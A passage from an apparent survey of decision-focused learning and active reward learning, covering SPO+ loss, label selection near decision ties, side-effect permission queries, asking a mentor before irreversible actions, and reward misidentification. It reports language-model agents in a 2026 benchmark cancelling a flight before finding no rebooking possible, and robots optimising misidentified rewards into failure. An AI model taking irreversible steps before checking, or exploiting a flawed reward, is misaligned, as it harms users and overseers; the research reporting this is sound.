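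The substitute can also lead to wrong decisions. Elmachtoub and Grigas proved that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the model, minimising SPO+ gives the right decisions if the costs vary continuously and symmetrically around their average and only one decision is best for the average costs. If the costs aren't symmetric, minimising SPO+ may give the wrong decisions. Suppose the first route is 1 minute faster on 60% of mornings, the second is 10 minutes faster on the other 40%, and the model can't tell the mornings apart. The second route is 3.4 minutes faster on average. But the average SPO+ loss is lowest when the model predicts that the first route is half a minute faster, so the driver takes the wrong route every day. Minimising squared error would make the model predict the average difference, and the driver would take the second route.

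Under suitable conditions, the results in *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (2021) limit how much SPO loss can remain once training has brought SPO+ close to its minimum. Mandi and colleagues' survey, which tests eleven methods on seven problems, also covers methods that get around the flatness by differentiating through the optimiser, smoothing its output, or averaging over random changes to the predictions. SPO+ is still used, for instance in *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026), which applies it to linear models.

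### Right and wrong model classes

Training for decisions helps most when the model can't be accurate everywhere. Suppose there are four levels of traffic, and the model has to predict the first route's lead with a straight line.

| Traffic level | True lead of the first route | Least-squares line | A line with zero SPO+ loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −3.6 | −4 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 5.2 | 3 |
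| 3 | 13 | 9.6 | 6.5 |

The least-squares line has the smaller total squared error, 39.2 against 55.5. But the 13-minute lead in the heaviest traffic pulls it upwards, so at level 1 it gives the wrong route and the driver loses a minute. The other line gives the right route every time.

Elmachtoub and Grigas tested this on a simulated grid of roads with 40 segments. Linear models predicted the time for each segment from five features, while the true times followed polynomials of degree 1 to 8. At degrees 1 and 2, SPO+ and least squares did about equally well, with least squares slightly ahead when the times were noisy. At higher degrees, SPO+ generally did best. With 1,000 training examples and degrees of 6 or 8, it clearly beat both least squares and a random forest, which doesn't assume a linear relationship. With 5,000 examples, the random forest did about as well as SPO+.

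Theoretical results are similar. Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020), in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, show that when the total cost is linear in the unknown quantities, as it is here, the regret of ordinary estimation can fall much faster with more data than the regret of methods trained directly on decisions. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, show that for a general class of nonlinear problems, with enough data, ordinary estimation does better if the model class contains the truth, and training for decisions does better if it doesn't. The first result is one of stochastic dominance, meaning that ordinary estimation is no more likely than training for decisions to exceed any given level of regret.

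Ordinary estimation probably does better when the model is correct because it uses more of the information in each observation. A morning with a 13-minute lead helps show how the lead grows with traffic, and if the model has the right form, that also helps locate the point where the lead is zero. Under the SPO loss, the same morning is another case that the model already gets right.

### Buying labels near a change of decision

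These results concern training on data the learner already has. If each label takes money or effort to collect, the learner can also use the decision to choose which labels to collect. *Decision-Focused Learning* (2026), a tutorial with the same main title as the survey, includes data collection among the statistical tools that researchers need to adapt when they care more about decisions than accuracy.

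Liu, Grigas and colleagues (2023), in *Active Learning For Contextual Linear Optimization*, give the example of a retailer that sets personal prices. It knows something about every customer, but it has to pay for a survey to estimate how much revenue each price would bring in from one of them. Their learner surveys a customer only if its prediction is close to a change of decision. It measures this with the distance to degeneracy, which is the smallest change in the predicted costs that would make two decisions tie for best. For decisions $v$ other than the current best,

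$$\nu(\hat c)=\min_{v}\frac{\hat c\cdot(v-w^*(\hat c))}{\|v-w^*(\hat c)\|}$$

Predicted times of 20 and 25 minutes are a distance of $5/\sqrt2\approx3.5$ from a tie, while predictions of 11.5 and 11 minutes are only 0.35 from one. If the true times are closer to the prediction than the prediction is to a tie, they lead to the same decision, so a label for that case has no value of information for its own decision.

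The algorithm works as follows.

1. The learner buys labels for a first group of cases and trains a model.
2. It goes through new cases in batches that double in size. It buys a label when the distance to degeneracy is below a threshold.
3. After each batch, it retrains on the labels from that batch, considering only models that also fitted the earlier batches well.
4. It lowers the threshold, roughly by half each time the batch size has grown sixteenfold.

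How many labels this saves depends on how rare near-ties are. Suppose the probability that a case lies within a distance $r$ of a tie falls at least as fast as $r^\kappa$ as $r$ shrinks. Among $T$ cases, the expected number of labels then grows no faster than about $T^{1-\kappa/4}$ for $\kappa$ below 4, ignoring logarithms. With $\kappa=2$, a hundred times as many cases require about ten times as many labels. This assumes the learner can find the model with the lowest SPO loss, which is usually intractable. Liu and colleagues prove separate results for squared error and SPO+ under stricter conditions. In one constructed example, their method needs at most 54,461 labels, while labelling cases as they arrive takes more than 2.6 million to guarantee the same accuracy. But the learner has to look through about 537 million unlabelled cases to choose which ones to label.

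The simulations compared the margin-based learner with one that labelled the same number of cases without selecting them. Both learners in each comparison trained with the same loss. The table gives the average regret of the learner without selection divided by that of the margin-based learner, so a ratio above 1 means that selection led to lower regret.

| Problem | Trained with SPO+ | Trained with squared error |
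|---|---|---|
| Shortest path, 3-by-3 grid, 5,000 labels | 108 | 5.2 |
| Shortest path, 5-by-5 grid, 5,000 labels | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Pricing, 1,051 labels for SPO+ and 288 for squared error | 9.1 | 0.8 |

The ratio of 108 is less impressive than it looks. On the smaller grid, 97% of the cases were far from any tie, so nearly all unselected labels were wasted, and both learners had very little regret anyway. Liu and colleagues compared the margin rule only with unselected labels, so the experiments don't show whether it beats information gain.

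The last column matters for preference learning because most systems there fit the reward by ordinary statistical methods. On both grids, where the model class was correct, selecting labels near a tie helped even with squared error. In the pricing problem, where the model class was wrong, selection helped with SPO+ but not clearly with squared error (the 90% interval for the ratio runs from 0.46 to 1.5). A learner can combine decision-relevant questions with ordinary estimation, but this seems safer when the model is roughly right.

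The margin rule also doesn't account for how uncertain each prediction is. In the earlier example with two forks, following it would mean asking about the first fork because the predicted difference there is 0, even though a wrong choice would do almost no harm.

### Choosing data for one patient's treatment

Filstroff, Sundin and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Active Learning for Bayesian Decision-Making*, do take this uncertainty into account. A doctor has to choose a treatment for a new patient and can pay to find out how some earlier patients fared. For each treatment, a Gaussian process predicts the outcome from the patient's characteristics. The learner draws samples from these models to estimate the probability that each treatment is best for the new patient. It then requests the earlier outcome that it expects to reduce the entropy of these probabilities the most:

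$$q^*=\arg\min_q\;\mathbb E_y\big[H(d_{\text{best}}\mid\mathcal D,q,y)\big]$$

Here $d_{\text{best}}$ is the best treatment for the new patient. A learner that maximises information about the models might instead ask about patients unlike this one, or improve its predictions for a treatment that has almost no chance of being best.

Filstroff and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. One was artificial, with four possible decisions, and another had 747 real patients with artificial outcomes and three decisions. The third had 606 people with suspected worsening arthritis of the knee, and the decision was which of five dates to choose for the next check-up. The learner started with 50 or 100 known outcomes and requested ten more, and the researchers repeated each experiment 200 times. Their method made the most correct decisions on all three datasets. On the knee data, it improved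 decisions considerably, while the alternatives barely helped. One alternative, which selected requests to learn about the new patient's outcomes but not about which decision was best, did poorly overall.

The main drawback is computation, since the learner has to retrain a model for every hypothetical outcome of every candidate. With 500 candidates and ten outcomes each, that is 5,000 retrainings per request. The score also ignores how bad each wrong decision would be. But it extends easily to many patients, because the learner can add up the entropies of their separate decisions.

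### World models that predict well and plan badly

Model-based reinforcement learning has the same split between prediction and decision. The agent learns a world model that predicts the results of its actions, then uses it to plan. Training usually rewards the model for assigning a high probability to the observed next state. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) found that this measure doesn't always correlate with how well the agent performs, a problem they call objective mismatch. A model doesn't have to be accurate everywhere to be good enough for one task, but high overall accuracy doesn't ensure that it is accurate enough in the few states that matter. As a first remedy, they gave some training examples more weight than others.

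Value-aware model learning goes further and measures an error by its effect on the predicted long-run value:

$$\Big|\sum_{s'}\big(P(s'\mid s,a)-\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\big)\,V(s')\Big|$$

Here $P$ gives the true probabilities of the next state $s'$, $\hat P$ gives the model's, and $V$ is the value of being in that state. Suppose a step along a ledge has a 0.98 probability of taking a robot to the next square, worth 3, and a 0.02 probability of taking it over the edge, worth −100. The step is worth 0.94 on average. One model gives the fall the correct probability but predicts a different safe square, also worth 3. It is wrong about the next state 98% of the time, but its value error is zero. Another model leaves out the fall. It is wrong only 2% of the time, but it overestimates the step's value as 3. If a safe detour is worth 2, a robot using the second model will choose the ledge and get 1.06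 less on average than it would from the detour.

The weakness of this approach is that $V$ depends on the reward. If the person turns out to care which safe square the robot lands on, the first model becomes useless. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) similarly describes objective mismatch as often acceptable for a single task but critical to fix when the environment changes. *DT²* (2026) is a compromise that trains a model to rank a set of candidate policies correctly, whereas earlier decision-focused methods mostly aimed for a model whose single best policy does well in reality.

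### Observed costs and unobserved values

Much of the geometry applies directly to reward learning, with a policy's expected visits as the decision $w$ and the reward as minus the cost. The SPO loss of an estimated reward is exactly the regret of the policy planned from it. The distance to degeneracy is how far the estimate would have to move before another policy became best. If the food robot values the apple at 6 and the corn at 5, this distance is about 0.7, whatever value the robot gives the cherry.

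The case for a special training loss is weaker. If the learner has a separate reward for every state, it doesn't have to trade accuracy in one state against accuracy in another. Planning with the average reward under its posterior already gives the highest expected return, so only the choice of questions can improve the decision. A reward model with a few features or a neural network does have to make such trades, so the results for wrong model classes are relevant there, although changing the loss can't add a feature the model lacks.

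Predictions trained only for decisions are also hard to reuse. The model that predicted 20 and 25 minutes led to the same choice between the two routes as perfect predictions would have. But if a third route opens that takes 15 minutes, and the model predicts this correctly, the driver will take it and arrive 5 minutes later than on the faster of the original routes.

The biggest difference is in the data. To compute the SPO loss or SPO+, a program needs the true costs of past cases, including the costs of options it didn't choose. When the costs are travel times, sensors can record how long each road took, and the program can test its predictions again the next day. Even then, as Liu and colleagues note, some costs may go unobserved. The retailer's surveys are closer to preference questions because they give only noisy estimates, but the retailer can later compare those estimates with what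 customers buy.

A person's answers never reveal the true reward in this way. The learner can estimate its expected regret from its posterior, but, as with ActiveVaR's stopping rule, the estimate is only as reliable as the prior and the model of the person. If the robot takes the apple route and the person would have preferred the corn, the robot can't detect this with its sensors and finds out only if the person tells it.

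## Asking about side effects and safety limits

If the food robot takes a route its owner dislikes, the owner can complain and the robot can take the other one tomorrow, but complaining won't repair a broken heirloom. Questions about such harms are hard to rank by their average value, because the harms are usually very unlikely but very severe.

### A small chance of a large loss

Suppose a household robot can ask its owner either whether to open the curtains or whether a box in the hallway holds anything fragile, but not both. The answer about the curtains has an even chance of leading to a choice worth 1 more, so that question is worth 0.5. Going around the box is 5 worse than pushing it safely, so without an answer the robot will push it aside. With probability 0.001, pushing it would break something, which would be 200 worse than going around. The box question is worth $0.001\times200=0.2$,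 so the robot asks about the curtains.

This ranking depends on the estimate of 0.001, and the robot probably has little evidence for it. If the robot has pushed 100 boxes without breaking anything, the chance of that is 90% if the risk is 0.001, 99% if it is 0.0001, and still 37% if it is 0.01. The box question is worth 0.2, 0.02 or 2 in these three cases, while the curtain question can't be worth more than 1. If the robot considers the three risks equally likely, the box question is worth 0.74 on average and ranks above the curtain question.

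Ranking the questions by worst-case regret also reverses their original order. Skipping the curtain question can lead to a regret of at most 1, while skipping the box question and pushing the box can lead to a regret of 200. This comparison doesn't require knowing the probability, but that also means it would be the same if the risk were one in a billion.

Another option is to forbid the robot to push any box without permission. It then has to go around unless it gets permission, which would save it 5 in 999 cases out of 1,000. The box question is now worth almost 5, so it ranks first even by average value. But whenever the robot can't ask, it gives up 5 to avoid an average loss of 0.2. Under a specification for language models in *SIGMA* (2026), a model should likewise accept a worse expected outcome in return for less variance where harm may be irreversible, because missed opportunities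 usually come up again.

### Permission for side effects

In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018), Zhang, Durfee and Singh apply a rule about permitted changes to every feature of the environment, such as the position of a box or the cleanliness of a carpet. The agent knows that some features are free, meaning it may change them, and that others are locked, meaning it must not. It treats the rest as locked until the person says otherwise. It already knows its reward and the effects of its actions, so it has to ask only about permissions.

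In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch in an office. It has four useful routes, listed from best to worst.

| Route | What it changes |
|---|---|
| 1 | The carpet |
| 2 | Box 1 and door 2 |
| 3 | Box 2 and door 2 |
| 4 | Door 2 |

The office also has a third box and a third door, but the robot's best policy never changes them, whatever else the person permits. A feature is relevant only if the best policy changes it under some set of permissions.

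To find the relevant features, the program first plans as if every unknown feature were free to change, which gives route 1. It then locks the carpet and plans again, which gives route 2 and adds box 1 and door 2 to the list. Locking other combinations from the growing list produces routes 3 and 4. The program computes each plan with a linear program that excludes states where a locked feature has changed. Here it has to plan for only 5 of the 16 combinations of the four relevant features. In the worst case it must plan for all of them, and their number doubles with each additional relevant feature.

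The agent may interrupt the person only once, to ask about $k$ features. Zhang, Durfee and Singh choose them by minimax regret, but here the regret compares questions instead of policies. Let $u(q,C)$ be the return of the best safe policy after the agent asks about the features in $q$, if the person would permit changes to the features in $C$. The agent asks

$$q^*=\arg\min_q\;\max_{q',\,C}\;\big[u(q',C)-u(q,C)\big]$$

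where $q'$ is any other question about $k$ features. Suppose a robot can ask about two of three rugs.

| Rugs the route dirties | Cost of the route |
|---|---|
| Red and blue | 0 |
| Red | 1 |
| Green | 10 |
| None | 20 |

If the robot asks about the red and blue rugs, the owner might refuse both but be willing to let it dirty the green one. The robot would then lose 20, when asking about the green rug would have reduced the loss to 10. If it asks about red and green, the worst case is that the owner would permit both red and blue. The robot then loses 1 instead of 0. Asking about red and green is therefore the minimax-regret choice, with a regret of 1 instead of 10. A greedy method would ask about red and blue, because those rugs are on the route with the lowest loss. Zhang, Durfee and Singh's slides include a similar case, also with regrets of 10 and 1.

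The greedy question can still be better on average. If the owner would permit each rug with probability 0.95, asking about red and blue gives an expected regret about 0.4 lower than asking about red and green. In simulations by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, the greedy method also caught up on expected regret as permission became nearly certain. It did worse at less extreme probabilities, and the choice of question mattered little when permission was very unlikely.

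The main experiment used 1,500 random 6-by-6 maps with ten carpets each. Carpeted squares had a movement cost of 0, and every other square had one between 0 and 1. The left column and top row had no carpets, so the robot always had one safe path. The minimax method found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search and took much less time as $k$ grew. The greedy method did nearly as well for small $k$ but fell behind when many carpets were relevant, with the largest gap at four questions and ten relevant carpets. A program supplied the answers, as in most of the earlier experiments.

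### A safe policy, or proof that there is none

The 2018 method starts from a safe policy and tries to improve it. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), Zhang, Durfee and Singh consider a robot that has no safe policy yet. It asks about one feature at a time until it either finds a safe policy or proves that none exists. If none exists, it tells the person that it can't do the task safely. A safe policy must also reach the goal, since otherwise the robot could always be safe by standing still.

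Suppose every route to the switch goes through a closed door and then over either a rug or a box. To use a route, the robot needs permission for the door and for either the rug or the box. To prove that no safe route exists, it needs one refusal on each route. A refusal for the door is enough, and so are refusals for both the rug and the box.

Zhang, Durfee and Singh choose questions that lead towards a safe policy by using irreducible infeasible sets, an idea from linear programming. A set of features is infeasible if locking all of them leaves no safe policy, even when everything else is free. An infeasible set is irreducible if freeing any one of its features would make a safe policy possible. This example has two such sets: the door alone, and the rug together with the box. The robot has a safe policy once it has permission to change at least one feature in every set.

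Each question can therefore make progress in two ways. If $p$ is the probability that the person permits a change to feature $\phi$, the score is

$$h(\phi)=p\,\frac{\text{infeasible sets containing }\phi}{\text{all remaining infeasible sets}}+(1-p)\,\frac{\text{routes that change }\phi}{\text{all remaining routes}}$$

Suppose the probability of permission is 0.5 for the door and 0.6 each for the rug and the box. The door scores $0.5\times\frac12+0.5\times\frac22=0.75$, while the rug and the box score 0.5 each. The robot therefore asks about the door first and needs 1.7 questions on average. If it instead picked the route most likely to be safe and asked first about the permission on that route it was most likely to get, it would start with the rug or the box and need 2.24 questions on average.

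With this score, the robot can ask more questions than it needs to when a safe policy is unlikely. If the probabilities are 0.9 for the door and 0.1 for the others, the robot still asks about the door first and needs 2.71 questions on average. Asking about the rug and then the box usually proves sooner that no safe route exists, so the robot needs only 2.09 on average. A second score finds this order by estimating how many questions remain after each answer, weighted by the probability that a safe policy exists.

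In simulations with 10 to 14 carpets, choosing questions by either score took almost as few questions as the best possible strategy. With 14 carpets, computing the best strategy took about 41 seconds per question, while computing either score took far less time. The second score did slightly better and was only a little slower. It also came closest to the ideal number of questions on larger maps with 40 carpets, where the program had only five seconds to list routes and infeasible sets.

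Both kinds of progress have the diminishing returns that gave edge cutting its guarantee, but the robot doesn't know in advance whether it will find a safe policy or a proof that none exists, so Zhang, Durfee and Singh have no bound for the combined score. Their formula for listing the infeasible sets can also miss some when routes overlap. If three routes change features 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 2 and 3, locking any two features blocks every route, but the formula finds no infeasible sets. A program that relied on it could conclude too soon that a safe policy exists. Solving the linear program again after each answer, as Zhang, Durfee and Singh do on the larger maps, avoids this error.

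### Limits that could rule out the best option

Unlike permission, which is either given or not, many safety limits are matters of degree, such as how close a car may get to other cars. *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits* (Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2022) studies problems where the reward is known but the limit has to be learned. One example is a manufacturer that wants the lowest-calorie cookie that at least 95% of customers like. The manufacturer can easily count calories but has to run a trial to find out whether people like a cookie.

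Suppose a 100-calorie recipe has already passed. A 110-calorie recipe doesn't need a trial, because it can't be the best choice even if everyone likes it. A 90-calorie recipe that has clearly failed doesn't need more trials either. The only recipes worth testing are those below 100 calories whose results are still uncertain.

The number of trials depends on a quantity much like $\psi^*$ in the linear bandit:

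$$\min_\lambda\;\max_{x:\,\theta\cdot x\,\ge\,\theta\cdot x^*}\;\frac{\|x\|^2_{A(\lambda)^{-1}}}{(\phi\cdot x)^2}$$

Here $\theta$ gives the known rewards and $\phi$ the unknown constraint values, and an option $x$ is acceptable if $\phi\cdot x\le0$. The denominator now measures how far an option is from the limit, instead of how far its reward is from the best. The maximum covers only the best acceptable option $x^*$ and options with at least as much reward. Because $x^*$ isn't known in advance, the algorithm, Adaptive Constraint Learning (ACOL), concentrates on the options that could still be best and narrows them down after each round.

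In one synthetic test, adding irrelevant features didn't increase the number of trials ACOL needed, but the number kept rising for a design that measured every option equally well. In a driving simulator, ACOL needed about 100,000 yes-or-no answers to choose among precomputed ways to drive. A version with narrower, hand-tuned confidence intervals needed about 1,000. This version no longer had the guarantee, but it still found the right answer every time if the intervals weren't too narrow. At three to five seconds per answer, it would take roughly an hour of a person's time instead of 80 to 140 hours.

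Lindner and colleagues also compared a strict limit with a penalty subtracted from the reward. They tested both in three scenarios, in which the car had to hold a steady speed, had to pull over, or found the road blocked by three vehicles. The penalty needed a different weight in each scenario. With the weight from the first scenario, the car tried to drive between the vehicles blocking the road, while a car with a strict limit stopped. The strict limit needed no adjustment, which suggests that limits can be easier to reuse than penalties.

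ACOL may test options that break the limit, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a road. Methods that test only options known to be safe learned much more slowly on one simple problem and got stuck on the others. The theory covers only a single linear constraint, but a car has to satisfy several.

### Asking before an irreversible action

Outside a simulator, an agent can't learn about irreversible harm by trial and error. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low, and the agent can't tell which is which without trying one. It needs either prior knowledge or a mentor, a person who shows what they would do in the current situation.

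A mentor doesn't help much if the agent rarely asks and can't apply the answers widely. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove that, in the worst case, an agent whose rate of questions falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. Suppose there are 10,000 equally common kinds of situation, and an answer about one reveals nothing about the others. In each kind, one of two actions is safe, and the other has a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. An agent that asks about only a few hundred kinds has to guess in the rest and is wrong about half the time. Over a million actions, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is below 1 in 100,000, although the mentor would have chosen the safe action every time.

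The result changes under two assumptions. The first is that the mentor's way of acting belongs to a known class that the agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. The second, local generalisation, is that an action the mentor chose in one situation is almost as safe in a similar situation as the mentor's own choice there.

1. It predicts what the mentor would do, based on earlier answers.
2. It looks for a similar situation in which the mentor chose that same action.
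3. If it finds one, it takes the action. Otherwise, it asks and does what the mentor shows it.

The second step concerns only the action the agent is about to take. A self-driving car that has often seen its mentor brake on wet roads would still ask before accelerating on one. The agent doesn't need to know how harmful a mistake would be, or even see its own rewards.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that as the number of steps grows, the agent's total chance of catastrophe approaches the mentor's, while the share of steps on which it asks approaches zero. The 2025 paper extends this result to total reward, in environments with infinitely many states and no resets. The guarantee is still relative to the mentor, so an agent with a mediocre mentor may not perform any better than that mentor.

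How often the agent asks questions can fall very slowly. If $n$ numbers describe each situation, the 2025 bound on questions over $T$ steps grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Ignoring constants, a million steps would allow about 32,000 questions with $n=1$ and about 530,000 with $n=10$, more than one for every two steps. These are upper limits, but they offer little assurance that a person could supervise a complex agent without constant interruptions.

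Today's language-model agents don't reliably ask in time. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. In each pair, the agent should act on one task but refuse or ask for clarification on the other, which differs by a small change. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 models scored below 50%. Some agents took an irreversible step before raising the problem. For example, when a user asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one, some cancelled first and then found that no suitable seat existed. Ability to complete tasks was largely unrelated to knowing when to stop, so better planning alone may not fix this.

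### Too much caution and too short a list

Each of these methods can produce an agent that asks constantly or gets little done. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) objects that the robot in the 2020 paper stops work if it can't avoid a forbidden side effect, even when its owner would accept some damage. For example, if pushing a box around a rug takes ten times as long as pushing it across, the owner may prefer to let the rug get a little dirty.

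Saisubramanian and colleagues propose giving the robot some slack, a limit on how much worse it may do its task in order to avoid side effects. If the fastest route takes 10 minutes and the slack is 5, the robot will take a 14-minute route around the rug, but not a 100-minute one. This suits harms that people can tolerate, and they restrict their method to side effects that aren't catastrophic. A rule that requires permission makes more sense for the heirloom.

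People may also be unavailable or too expensive to ask. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) replaces the mentor with an option to do nothing. The agent follows its usual policy only where it can guarantee that a mistake won't be catastrophic. This helps only where doing nothing is safe, and a car in the middle of a motorway can't safely do nothing.

Permission can also depend on context. An owner may let the robot open a door if it closes the door afterwards, or leave inside doors open only while the outside door is shut. Zhang, Durfee and Singh suggest adding such conditions to the possible questions. When they did this for doors, the greedy method asked two questions about the same door. The minimax method asked about the door and the carpet, because closing a door takes only one extra step. With many conditions, the number of cases could grow as large as the number of states. A robot can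 avoid this and still be safe by always following the strictest plausible condition, such as closing every door, but it will miss some shortcuts.

The hardest objection to answer is that someone has to list the features before the robot can ask about them. If the list includes the box but not the cat that escapes through the open door, the robot can't ask about the cat. Saisubramanian and colleagues instead let the robot learn a penalty after deployment, from people's feedback or from its own exploration. Their robot can discover a side effect that its designers overlooked, but sometimes only by causing it. They also suggest that people change the environment, for instance by rolling up the rug. The robot then doesn't have to learn anything, but someone has to notice the problem first.

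## How unasked questions become blind spots when the situation changes

The household robot couldn't have asked about the cat, because the cat wasn't on its list. The food robot could have asked about the pear, but it was right not to at the time, because no answer would have changed its route. If the robot's situation changes later, the harm from skipping the question can far outweigh the burden of asking it.

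A blind spot is a distinction that people care about and that the learner never asked about, but that its later behaviour depends on. The gap is harmless until the learner's behaviour depends on that distinction.

### From a skipped question to a wrong choice

The food robot first expected each food to be worth 5. It asked about the apple and the corn, learned they were worth 6 and 4, and took the apple route. Now suppose the apple disappears and someone removes a wall, which brings the pear within reach. The robot can collect either the corn or the pear, and both routes pass the cherry. The robot goes wrong in four steps.

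1. On the original map, the robot skips the question about the pear, because neither of its candidate routes reaches the pear.
2. Its belief about the pear therefore stays at the prior, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 4.
3. The new map makes the choice of route depend on whether the pear is worth more than the corn.
4. The robot compares 5 with 4 and takes the pear.

If the pear's true value is −3, the regret is $4-(-3)=7$. A learner that had used its two questions on the cherry and the pear would avoid this loss, because it would compare −3 for the pear with its initial guess of 5 for the corn. But on the original map, that learner could only guess between the apple and the corn, and it would lose 2 half the time.

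| Foods asked about | Regret on the original map | Regret on the new map |
|---|---|---|
| Apple and corn | 0 | 7 |
| Cherry and pear | 1 on average | 0 |

The robot's prior gives a 40% chance that the pear is worth less than the corn, though only a 2% chance that it is worth as little as −3. The robot's expected regret from taking the pear is about 1.15, so an exact answer about the pear, which was worth nothing on the original map, is worth about 1.15 on the new one. The robot never asked about the cherry either, but that isn't a blind spot as long as both routes pass it.

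### What makes a skipped question matter

Removing the wall let the robot reach a new state, but a skipped question can also start to matter when the agent gets a new option that combines familiar states. Suppose a shortcut opens on the original map that lets the robot collect both the apple and the corn if it skips the cherry. The shortcut returns 10, while the apple route returns 6 plus the value of the cherry. The robot now has to know whether the cherry is worth more than 4, and it can rely only on its prior to judge this.

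A change in how actions work can have the same effect. If the floor near the apple becomes slippery and the robot slides past the cherry half the time, the apple route returns 6 plus half the cherry's value, and the corn route returns 4 plus the cherry's full value. The cherry's value no longer cancels out, and the corn route is better if the cherry is worth more than 4.

A stronger optimiser can make a skipped question matter even if the environment stays the same. For example, a better planning algorithm might find a route to the pear that the old one missed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the same problem in language models when training leads them to produce responses unlike the ones people compared.

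Optimisation also tends to pick out the reward model's largest errors. Suppose an agent chooses among unfamiliar options that are all equally good, and the model's errors on them are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score of the option it picks will be about 2.5 too high on average if it considers 100 options, and about 3.9 too high if it considers 10,000. A low average error on the training data doesn't prevent this. If the average error is 0.01 and one state makes up a thousandth of the data, the error in that state could be as large as 10, and an agent that goes straight to that state will be exposed to the whole error.

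For changed dynamics, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves a bound for a learner that sees demonstrations in one set of environments and then acts in a new environment $P$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret is at most

$$\frac{d_\star d_U}{nm}+g_\perp(P)\,B^2$$

Here $nm$ is the number of demonstrations, and $d_\star$ and $d_U$ grow with the number of reward parameters that the training environments can reveal. $B$ limits the size of the parameters, and $g_\perp(P)$ measures how strongly the best behaviour in $P$ depends on what those environments can't reveal. More demonstrations in the same environments shrink the first term but leave the second unchanged. The theorem covers demonstrations, and its gaps come from what the feedback can't reveal, but a preference question that the learner could have asked and skipped leaves the same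 kind of gap.

The paper's simulations used small random environments with 20 states. After 100 demonstrations in a single environment, the learned reward led to a worst-case loss of 0.18 across 1,000 new environments. When the learner cycled through ten very different environments, the loss was 0.03. Copying the expert's actions from a single environment gave a loss of 0.15, slightly better than the reward learned there, although transfer to new environments is supposed to be the advantage of learning a reward.

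### Keeping the posterior or keeping one estimate

IDRL plans with the average of its posterior, which loses nothing on the original map. But a designer who saves only that average for later use has values of 6 for the apple, 4 for the corn, and 5 each for the cherry and the pear. The person supplied the 6 and the 4, while the two 5s come from the prior. The saved reward function doesn't record this difference, so any error in the 5s is hidden.

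If the designer saves the whole posterior, the robot can also tell from it that its value for the corn is exact and its value for the pear could easily be off by 4. When the map changes, it can calculate that a question about the pear is now worth 1.15, and ask. If nobody is available to answer, it can act cautiously, for example by valuing each food at one standard deviation below its mean. That gives 1 for the pear and 4 for the corn, so it takes the corn. This choice lowers the expected value by 1, because the pear is worth 1 more than the corn on average.

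Keeping the posterior helps only if the robot uses it to ask questions or to be careful. A robot that only maximises its expected return will take the pear whether or not it keeps the posterior. The posterior also has to be wide enough where the robot knows little. If the robot had started with a standard deviation of 0.5 for the pear, it would give the corn only a 2% chance of being better, and a question about the pear would seem almost worthless.

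The robot's 5 for the pear is a guess that someone thought about, but a neural-network reward model often has no explicit prior. *GIFT* (2026), which presents a method for adapting robots to new settings, warns that such a model may give arbitrary or misleading values to states its training didn't cover.

### Accurate rewards that produce bad behaviour

A learned reward can predict people's preferences well and still lead to poor behaviour when an agent optimises it. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, call this reward misidentification. They took policies trained on the true reward, made them act randomly to varying degrees, and recorded 324 attempts at each task. A program then compared every pair by the true reward, giving 52,326 comparisons. They trained a network on these comparisons to learn a reward,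 then trained a new agent on the learned reward for a million steps. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Task for a simulated robot arm | Correct predictions on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

On all three tasks, the learned reward scored the failing policy higher than the policy trained on the true reward, so the training algorithm didn't cause the failures. In the feeding task, the scores were 277 and 124.

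The feeding robot's mistake is much like the food robot's. Let $x$ be the spoon's position in centimetres, negative in front of the mouth, 0 at the mouth and positive behind it. The true reward for closeness is $-|x|$. Most of the recorded attempts approached from the front, where $-|x|$ and $x$ are equal, and the network learned something close to $x$. Both rewards are −10 at 10 cm in front of the mouth, but at 10 cm behind it the true reward is −10 and the learned one is +10, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. A few comparisons between spoon positions behind the head would have exposed the error, but hardly any of the recorded attempts had gone there.

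Better predictions didn't reliably help. In one test, a larger network's reward was closer to the true reward than a smaller network's on the behaviour in the comparisons (EPIC distances of 0.21 and 0.23), but further from it on the behaviour the agent went on to learn (0.71 and 0.60). More data did help on a running task whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed. The learned reward was higher for the worse policy after 780 comparisons, but higher for the better policy after 52,326.

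These comparisons came from a fixed set of attempts, so the main experiment doesn't test decision-relevant questions. In a follow-up that comes closer, Tien and colleagues repeatedly sampled ten attempts from the newest policy, compared them with one another and with the old attempts, and retrained both the reward and the policy. After 50 rounds, the reward still predicted preferences well and the policy still performed poorly. Asking about current behaviour evidently doesn't always correct a misidentified reward. However, Tien and colleagues call this test preliminary, and a large stock of old answers diluted the new ones.

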